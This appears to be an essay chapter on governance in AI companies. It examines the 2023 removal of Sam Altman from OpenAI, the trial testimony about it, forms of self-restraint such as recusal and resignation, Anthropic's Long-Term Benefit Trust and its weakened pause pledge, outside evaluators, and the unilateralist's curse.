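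Most or all of the screenshots and many of the stories came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo stated, for example, that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he didn't ask Brockman about Murati's claim that Brockman had "essentially" been fired from the payments company Stripe. He said "It didn't occur to me" when OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo.

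He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they ever did. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He did not say that anything in the memo had turned out to be false.

The directors had sources besides the memo. Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves, and Murati had spoken to the board directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that these conversations were a significant factor in the decision. Murati had put some of her complaints about Altman's management in a document dated September 2022, which she apparently gave to him. He therefore knew she was unhappy with him, but he did not know that her evidence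 had reached the board.

### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day. In their statement they wrote, without giving an example, that a "deliberative review process" had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it hard for the board to do its job.

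The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left the same day, including the director of research. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

The executives then wanted to know what Altman had done. At one meeting they gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise leave. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in blunter words than he could reproduce, that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

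That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified that under the proposal Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had suggested it. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors. They were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

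By Sunday evening Murati was exchanging texts with Altman about getting him back. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and Altman asked why, then, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him to return. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman and offered to take OpenAI's staff as well.

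Within days more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati's name was first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had wanted to save the company from destruction. On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

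### What the trial settled

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in late April 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission for profit. His lawyers used the removal to suggest that Altman could not be believed. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud* reports that they also used it to suggest that he had prevented the charity's board from doing its job.

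Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman had lied to people or misled them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman told the court he didn't know what they had said but disagreed with it. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. The witnesses and documents conflict on several other points.

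| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Altman deceive the board? | Toner and McCauley: he showed a pattern of dishonesty | Altman: "I was not trying to deceive the board" |
| Had OpenAI's lawyers said that the GPT-4 Turbo model needed no safety review? | Altman told Murati that they had | Murati: Jason Kwon, who led the legal team, told her something different |
| How carefully did the directors decide? | Their 2023 statement: after a deliberative review | Sutskever: the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced |
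| Why did Murati stop being interim chief executive? | The staff letter: the board replaced her, against the company's interests | Toner: Murati would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision |
| Who wanted the merger? | Sutskever: Toner seemed the most supportive | Toner: his account of the talks is untrue |

*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* recounts Murati's answer about GPT-4 Turbo. Her answer matters because the same episode appears in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever had never checked it with Kwon, but Murati testified under oath that she had. She still called the difference between Altman and Kwon a "misalignment", which leaves some room for Altman's explanation.

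Sutskever's financial interests also affect how much weight his evidence deserves. He still owned part of OpenAI, his stake had grown in value, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. This gave him a reason to protect OpenAI and its chief executive, which adds weight to his confirmation that the memo's central accusation was his view at the time. His memory of the merger talks is less reliable, since he was unsure of the day and of who had proposed what. Toner also has an interest in playing the talks down, but nobody disputes that they took place.

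On 18 May the jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The case headed for an appeal. The court therefore never decided whether Altman had misled the directors, and Musk's claim did not include whether the directors had treated Altman fairly.

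### What WilmerHale found and OpenAI published

OpenAI ordered the only formal inquiry into the removal. In December 2023, a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They hurried, and did not notify key stakeholders in advance, conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. The firm concluded that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

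That last finding doesn't mean the board was wrong to remove Altman, because it could have been allowed to remove him without being required to. WilmerHale confirmed only that the directors had stated their reason honestly. The published summary doesn't show whether they were right about Altman's candour, and Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary left the loss of trust unexplained.

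OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) records that OpenAI released the summary but no full report, so readers can't see which of the directors' examples the lawyers checked or what Altman said about them. The committee members who chose what to publish had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and they were overseeing a company whose staff had just threatened to quit if he didn't return. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but even independent people in their position would have had good reasons to want the matter closed.

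WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This finding and the former directors' account, whose examples include a safety committee's approvals, can both be right if the directors were worried about the false report rather than the danger of the particular model. Schizer argued similarly at the trial that a board cannot accept a chief executive's false claim that a model needs no safety review, even if the model proves safe. He was assuming for the sake of argument that Musk's lawyers could prove the claim was false.

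### Judging the decision

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and no court or reviewer has found otherwise. The decision was therefore lawful, but a fair procedure requires more than legal authority.

How good the directors' evidence had to be depends on what they were trying to establish. They were the best judges of whether they still trusted Altman. Toner, for example, knew without an outside investigation that he had reported three approvals when there was one. But the memo's claims about what he did to executives came mostly from one person, who was sometimes repeating what somebody else had told her, and one phone call to Lightcap or Kwon could have supported or weakened them. The directors had enough evidence to justify a serious investigation, and perhaps enough to justify losing confidence in Altman, but they had not tested the accusations that would have mattered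 most to the staff.

The board gave Altman no hearing, which put him in much the same position as Ruth, the invented director whose colleagues voted her out while she was travelling. The directors' reason was that a warning would have let him stop them. Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Toner said in 2024 that as soon as Altman suspected anything, he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board. The fear was realistic, since the directors needed every one of their votes, and Sutskever changed sides three days after the announcement.

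Critics answer that secrecy only postponed Altman's resistance until after the vote, when he was free to campaign and the directors had no allies. The four directors could also have kept their plans secret until the final meeting and still given him a hearing there. They could have put their best-documented examples to him, listened for an hour and then voted, which would have left him little time to put pressure on anyone. He might still have persuaded one of them, but if he had done so by giving good answers, the hearing would have served its purpose. Alternatively, they could have suspended him while outside lawyers checked the memo. A suspension might have provoked the same revolt, but the directors could then have told the staff that they had not yet made up their minds.

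Giving notice to the people affected was harder, because the directors could not warn several hundred employees and keep the decision secret. But they could have briefed Microsoft's chief executive and a few senior managers shortly before the announcement, with reasons. They did tell Murati, but this failed because they did not make sure she would defend the decision in public. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Since the directors were depending on Murati, they should have secured her public support before they voted.

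The board's public reason was accurate but too vague to evaluate. A researcher who read that Altman had not been "consistently candid" could not tell how serious his conduct had been. Fear that Altman would block the vote cannot explain this vagueness, because the vote was over. One likely difficulty is that the directors' main witnesses had not agreed to speak up. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. The directors could still have described their own experience, such as the misreported approvals, without naming Murati.

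The independent directors owned no shares, so they had nothing to gain financially from OpenAI's success, but board members had other conflicts of interest. Toner was judging Altman, who had been trying to remove her from the board. D'Angelo's company ran Poe, a chatbot service that competed with some of OpenAI's products. Sutskever had the most serious conflict, because he made the accusation, assembled the evidence and then voted on it. He was also a party to one of the disputes in the memo, in which Altman had supposedly told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

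The usual remedy is recusal, but if Sutskever had presented his evidence and then abstained, only three of the six directors would have remained in favour, one short of a majority. The same principle would have required Altman and Brockman to stand aside, but neither was likely to do so willingly. Because the board had failed to fill its vacant seats, it was too small to judge its chief executive impartially.

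### The claim that it was an effective altruist coup

Many people in the technology industry blamed effective altruism for the removal at the time. OpenAI's lawyer later raised the subject with Sutskever, asking him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and about Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. The board did have links to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky gave up his seat. McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

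The merger talks are the best evidence for the theory. If Toner supported putting OpenAI under Anthropic's leadership, she was prepared to hand it to a company with close personal ties to her former employer. But the talks came after the dismissal. If the directors had planned to give OpenAI to Anthropic, they would probably have asked Anthropic about practical obstacles beforehand, and they probably wouldn't have started by appointing Murati. The talks look more like an attempt to find new leaders because the existing ones were threatening to leave. OpenAI's charter also anticipated helping a rival in some circumstances, so the idea was less strange there than it would have been at another company.

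The votes don't fit the theory well either. Two directors with links to effective altruism could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and had supported removing Toner only weeks earlier. Altman's side accepted D'Angelo as a member of the new board. The memo's evidence came from Murati, who described her concerns as "completely management related". None of these three is known as an effective altruist.

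In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Mowshowitz concludes that lying and poor management caused the dismissal and that Altman's side used effective altruism as a scapegoat. He is sympathetic to AI safety advocates, but his conclusion matches what all four directors signed in 2023, what three of them later swore to, and what WilmerHale reported to a board that had no wish to make them look good.

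The directors' beliefs about AI may still have affected how they weighed the evidence. McCauley said that the board's doubts grew more serious because "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects OpenAI's technology to transform the world has more reason to worry about a misreported safety approval than one who expects it only to improve search engines. The same belief may explain Toner's reported remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. She was right in principle, because a charity's directors serve its purpose rather than the survival of its business, but the remark must have sounded contemptuous to people who had spent years building the company. Sutskever agreed that the claim could be true in extreme circumstances but thought it was clearly false that weekend.

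### When staff and investors can undo a lawful decision

The staff's revolt shows that the decision lacked perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't by itself show that the decision was unfair. Employees had mixed motives for signing the letter. Many trusted Altman, and some were angry about the process, which the letter directly criticized. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Some may have signed because their colleagues had. We can't infer from the number of signatures how many would have accepted the dismissal after a proper hearing.

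The letter was also a poor guide to whether the directors had served their mission, because OpenAI's charity existed to benefit humanity and the letter reflected only the views of the employees who signed it. If staff and investors can reverse any decision that threatens the value of their shares, the charity's control over the business is only nominal, and a chief executive with their support can ignore the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

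The staff and Microsoft acted within their rights in resisting the board, since employees may resign and another company may hire them. The board had the right to choose who ran OpenAI, but to carry out its decision it needed the cooperation of people who were not obliged to give it. WilmerHale found that the directors had not foreseen the trouble that followed. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

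A lawful procedure can therefore be legitimate even if others have the power to undo it. A fair hearing would still have been fair if the staff had ignored the result, but the directors had not held one. When the executives asked for reasons, the directors could not point to an investigation, an answer from Altman or a finding by anyone outside the dispute. They asked several hundred staff to trust their judgement over that of a chief executive the staff knew much better.

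Mowshowitz thinks the removal would have succeeded if the directors had been open about their reasons from the start, but nobody can know. Altman had Microsoft's support, and a hearing would not have changed the price of anyone's shares. But it might have given Murati and Sutskever more reason to stand by the decision, and the revolt would have been much weaker without their signatures.

Afterwards OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It did not say whether the guidelines entitle a chief executive to a hearing or require the board to explain a dismissal. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, on the day OpenAI published the review's findings.

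## Giving up roles, stepping aside and binding one's own future choices

Three of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman had little choice about leaving OpenAI's board, because their departure was part of the deal that brought him back. People with power can also limit it before anyone forces them to, in at least four ways. These differ in what people give up and in what others can reasonably infer from them.

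### Four forms of restraint

Recusal is the mildest of these measures. An office-holder keeps her role but stays out of a decision because she has a conflict of interest. She gives up her vote on that decision, and her colleagues have to make it without her knowledge of the subject. By recusing herself, she admits that the interest could sway her.

An advocate who resigns gives up the whole role, including its salary, influence and inside information, and can seldom get them back. Resigning sends a strong signal, but people also resign because they are tired or have a better offer, so someone who leaves in protest has to say so.

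An advocate who accepts removal leaves quietly when the people entitled to dismiss her do so, even if she thinks they are wrong. She gives up the chance to rally staff or donors against them, and perhaps to clear her name. Leaving this way suggests that she regarded her power as lent to her. She cannot prove this in advance, but organisations can make removal easier by keeping terms short.

Self-binding means accepting a rule or an overseer that limits one's own later choices. The drawbacks come later, when the rule becomes burdensome or stops making sense. By binding herself, an advocate tells others that she expects to be tempted and wants them to be able to rely on her anyway, but they should believe this only if the rule would be hard for her to undo.

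An act is better evidence of sincerity when the person sacrifices something by doing it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement was convincing partly because of what he stood to lose. A grant-maker who recuses herself from a vote her side was certain to win gives up nothing, so her recusal is weaker evidence.

### When recusal is not enough

Recusal works well when the conflict affects only a small part of the job. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. He gave it up in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, and six others founded Anthropic. If he had stayed and recused himself whenever a competitor run by his wife came up, he would have missed most discussions of strategy, so resigning was the sensible choice. Open Philanthropy still had a connection with the board, because Toner, its former employee, joined the same year.

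Karnofsky had the same conflict at Open Philanthropy, but he stayed there. By October 2023 he was no longer chief executive, but Politico described him as the organisation's director of AI strategy. Any recusals he made in that role are hard to assess because neither he nor Open Philanthropy is known to have published a list of them. Recusing himself only from grants that mentioned Anthropic would not have been enough, since a strategy for AI affects every leading AI company. He had left by early 2025, when he joined Anthropic's staff.

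William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead took most of a year to go from recusal to resignation. Both were trustees of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beckstead had also run the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, they recused themselves from the charities' decisions about it. But FTX was now the charities' main problem, because the charities had taken its money and faced questions from a regulator and claims from the bankruptcy estate. Until they left in the second half of 2023, two experienced trustees held seats but could not help with the boards' most urgent work. They could have made room for trustees without a conflict of interest much sooner, though resigning in the first weeks might have looked like running away.

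Jason Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023, two months after Politico reported that he was a trustee while leading RAND. Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work. His choice was easier than most because he gave up a part-time position and kept his main job.

### "Someone worse would take my place"

People who consider resigning in protest often decide against it because a less careful person would replace them. This replacement argument is sometimes right. Suppose Martin runs safety testing at an AI company he thinks is moving too fast. He needs to compare the harm he expects if he stays with the harm he expects under a successor, minus any good his public resignation would do. The first row shows what his estimates might be, in arbitrary units.

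| Case | Harm if he stays | Harm under a successor | Value of the signal | Harm if he resigns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's own estimates | 40 | 50 | 5 | 45 | Stay |
| The successor is nearly as careful | 40 | 44 | 5 | 39 | Resign |
| Martin's good name reassures regulators | 48 | 50 | 5 | 45 | Resign |
| The successor is nearly as careful, but nobody notices the resignation | 40 | 44 | 1 | 43 | Stay |

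Small errors change the answer. The third row is easy to overlook, because Martin may do harm just by lending the company his reputation, even if he does his job well. The comparison leaves out timing. If he stays, he can still resign later over something worse, but managers will stop fearing his resignation if he puts up with everything.

Martin is badly placed to fill in the table. He would lose his salary, shares and standing if he left, so he has reasons to prefer the first row. He knows his own good intentions and is comparing them with those of a stranger he has imagined. He will never find out how the stranger would have done, so he can't use experience to correct his judgment. Yudkowsky's warning about seizing power also applies to keeping it, which can seem just as altruistic.

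The argument for staying because a successor would be worse can also mislead a group, even if each member is right about their own successor. If ten safety managers at different companies each expect that resigning alone would achieve nothing, all ten stay, though resigning together might have prompted an inquiry. Their staying also lets each company cite its safety manager as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

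Some people have the opposite bias, towards leaving. An exhausted employee may want an honourable reason to go, and Coxon's enormous audience may lead others to overestimate how many people would listen to them. Martin could ask somebody who gains nothing either way to check his estimates. He could also tell that person what would make him resign, such as the release of a model that had failed his tests, before he gets used to the idea of such a release.

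Robert O'Callahan, an engineer, resigned from Google in autumn 2026. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that he had enjoyed his work and loved the people. But his team was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Nothing suggests that he was making the chips any safer than another engineer would, so the usual argument that a replacement would do worse gave him little reason to stay. Google can presumably replace him, so his departure may not have slowed the chips much, which leaves the signal it sent as the main practical benefit. But he wrote that he "had to quit", which does not sound like the result of a calculation. A person can refuse to do work he thinks harmful even if someone else will do it.

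### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's founders tried to bind themselves by giving part of their power to a trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), outside lawyers for the company who helped draft the arrangement, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Its trustees receive advance notice of certain important decisions and can ask for information, though the company may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. They serve one-year terms so that their peers reconsider them often.

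Anthropic chose the first five trustees itself: Matheny, Neil "Buddy" Shah, Paul Christiano, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures' American charity. Christiano, the only alignment researcher among them, left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Later trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whom Anthropic praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs.

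How firmly the trust binds Anthropic depends on who can change it. Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make a major amendment:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders votes for it, whether or not the trustees agree. The required supermajority grows over time.

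The lawyers called the last route a failsafe. There is a good argument for having one, because an untested body whose members no outsider could remove might block sensible decisions. But a failsafe also gives a way around the trustees to the people they are supposed to restrain. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The lawyers also said that the company and large, long-standing stockholders may go to court to enforce the trust, but they mentioned no such right for the public, in whose interest the trustees are meant to act.

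Outsiders still can't read the trust agreement. In October 2026, the LessWrong writer loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that any such provision must be in the unpublished agreement. The share structure for the stock market listing then added another possible way to override the trust. Mowshowitz, who thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, notes that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If his reading is right, Anthropic's staff could help defeat the trustees with a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

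The trust's main recorded activity before the filing was choosing directors. By early October it had filled three of its four seats on the seven-member board, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided a three-to-three split between the trust's choices and the other directors. The directors may never split that way, but while the fourth seat was vacant, the trust did not have the working majority that Anthropic advertised.

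The directors the trust chose have some responsibility for safety, since Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. But the trust's power has also weakened another check. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent committee to nominate directors, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The founders can also name people to inherit their votes if they become unable to serve. According to TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, the names need internal approval but remain secret.

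There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or opposing management. They may have had no reason to, or they may settle disagreements privately. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after Altman's removal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Investors had reason to be reassured, but anyone hoping the trust could stop a reckless chief executive would want to know exactly what Israel had ruled out. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) was still asking in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no".

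### The pledge to pause

Anthropic also tried to bind itself through its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, the company promised to pause training of more powerful models if their abilities outpaced the safeguards it had specified. A later version allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival without comparable ones reached a dangerous level of capability. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees could not veto the changes.

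In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment with a weaker one, under which it would consider delaying development on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It added that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards without help from governments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone.

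This is the replacement argument applied to a company, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic had capable rivals in early 2026, and a lone pause might have achieved little. But the company was judging how careless its competitors were, how much good its example would do and whether to give up a fortune, and it had an interest in each answer. Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, had a household stake in the company worth billions of dollars. His reasons may still have been sound, but they would have been more convincing from an outsider with no shares.

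Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that it changed the policy openly, and that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one the company expects to break. But the original pledge was supposed to withstand competitive pressure, and a promise to pause has little value if the company will keep it only when it is comfortably ahead. People who had taken jobs at Anthropic or accepted lighter regulation of it because of the pledge also had no say in its removal.

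When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei made a promise that sounded much like the old one. He wrote that the company would pace its training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his assurance that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not name a threshold or an outside judge. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the company's filing for investors, which on Mowshowitz's reading rules out slowing down unilaterally, so Amodei can satisfy both statements only if he never has to choose between a model's safety and keeping up with rivals.

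### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Such evaluators can make it harder for a company to break a safety commitment unnoticed, but they have no power to block its actions.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before.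 OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The companies then announced rather different arrangements. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms Anthropic gave METR in October, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* goes through the agreements OpenAI signed with four groups in November.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
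|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Agreed for each project, with limits on which staff they may talk to and no access to the company's internal chat |
| Subject | Levels of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Set topics, such as METR's search for misbehaviour in one large training run |
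| Publication | No veto. Anthropic may remove material only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it removes too much | Varies. Apollo Research may publish unfavourable findings, but Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic has kept most of its promise with METR, though a report that it dislikes will be a stronger test. Its first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was less reassuring. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since late 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement, reported by Clubic, that evaluators should not depend on it financially. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody doing this work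 should have other significant business with the company under review.

OpenAI has so far done less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements as a first step and thinks OpenAI chose credible groups, but he points out that none of the groups will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Some projects are also short. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks.

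In October OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and evaluators inside a company learn much less if its staff are afraid to talk to them.

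Even complete access to a model would not make it safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test's particular settings.

### Where these norms stand on the adoption ladder

Recusal has reached the third stage in many organisations, whose conflict-of-interest policies require it. It seldom reaches the fourth, because boards and funders rarely publish who recused themselves from which decisions. People who have resigned in protest have publicly supported the practice, but it could hardly become a rule. The one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees provide a form of removal. MacAskill, Beckstead and Matheny all left their posts without a public finding that they had broken a rule, so their departures don't count as sanctions.

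Some self-binding commitments have become stronger and others weaker. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a written rule with real powers, though outsiders can't see all its terms. The pause commitment was a written rule from 2023 until February 2026, but now only a conditional promise remains, which Anthropic interprets for itself. Outside evaluation has reached the monitoring stage at Anthropic through METR. OpenAI has committed to it in writing for a few narrow projects, but the employee-level access that Altman promised is backed only by his public endorsement.

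No regulator or court is known to have penalised Anthropic for dropping its pledge. Investors also seemed undeterred, since they bought $81.3 billion of its shares nine months later.

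## Cooperating with rivals and people who disagree

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone partly because careless rivals would carry on without it. A company that will slow down only if others do needs an agreement with its competitors. Advocates who want a law similarly need votes from legislators who don't share their fears.

Cooperativeness means taking other people's aims into account and keeping your agreements with them. Pluralism means leaving room for values you don't share, even when the people who hold them have nothing to offer you.

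In a hypothetical case, Omar runs a charity concerned with catastrophic AI risk, and Grace runs a civil rights group that worries about software unfairly rejecting job applicants. Each wants a clause in the same state bill. If Omar praises Grace's testimony and then asks the bill's author to cut her clause, he is being polite but uncooperative. If he drops his own clause because she dislikes it, he is conceding. Cooperating means looking for a bill that serves them both and keeping his promise to support her clause even after his own is safe. Pluralism also requires that when the state sets up an AI advisory board, he doesn't try to fill it with people who rank the dangers as he does, even though Grace could not stop him.

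### Why altruists might cooperate

In *Considering Considerateness*, an essay for the effective altruism movement, Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued that people trying to do good should be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires. By this they meant treating others with regard for how they would like to be treated. A friendly or honest act usually does little good directly, but it earns trust and makes other people more willing to cooperate. These effects are larger in a close-knit movement, because members remember how you behaved and outsiders judge the whole movement by it. They thought effective altruists had an extra reason to be considerate, because many people already suspect consequentialists of being callous and breaking rules.

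They admitted that the argument is weaker for anyone who thinks most of the important work has to happen within a few years, since trust takes time to bring benefits. An argument based on reputation also implies that Omar should be most considerate to the powerful, because he gains more from the goodwill of an AI company's chief executive than from Grace's. Pluralism needs a different basis, which is that Omar may have ranked the dangers wrongly and that the people Grace represents have a right to a say whether or not they can help him.

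Toby Ord offered another reason to cooperate in *Moral Trade* (2015). People with different moral views can sometimes make an exchange that both think makes the world better. For example, a man who cares mainly about poverty might give up meat if a vegetarian friend donates to a poverty charity. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik similarly argued that groups with different values often do better by compromising than by fighting for everything they want. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites both in arguing that even a group with one overriding aim will achieve more of that aim by cooperating.

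Suppose Omar's clause is worth 10 units to him and 2 to Grace, while hers is worth 10 to her and 2 to him. If they fight and each has an even chance of getting only their own clause passed, each can expect 6 units. If they agree on a bill that contains both clauses at 70% of full strength, each gets 7 + 1.4, or 8.4. The compromise is better than a fight as long as the clauses keep more than half their value.

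Such a deal depends on Grace believing both that Omar will do what he promised and that he wasn't going to do it anyway. The second is harder to check. For example, a company that offers to delay a model may have needed the extra time.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason for caution that applies even when everyone involved wants the same thing. If N groups can each carry out a harmful act, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups that are each 90% reliable, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

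Whoever acts is like the winner of an auction. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

If a majority of the ten groups (at least six) must approve, the chance that the harmful act goes ahead falls from 65% to about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. Requiring only two groups to agree would cut it to 26%. But these figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens if some or all of the risk comes from a faulty report that misleads all ten at once. In every row, each group still has a 10% chance of being wrong.

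| Source of each group's 10% risk of error | Harm if any one group may act | Harm if six must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Its own separate mistakes | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half from one shared report, half from its own mistakes | 45% | 5% |
| One shared report | 10% | 10% |

If ten groups share all their errors, a vote among them is no more reliable than the judgment of one. AI safety advocates often read the same forecasts, train in the same programmes and take money from the same funders, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Asking one well-informed person from outside the field may help more than asking five more allies.

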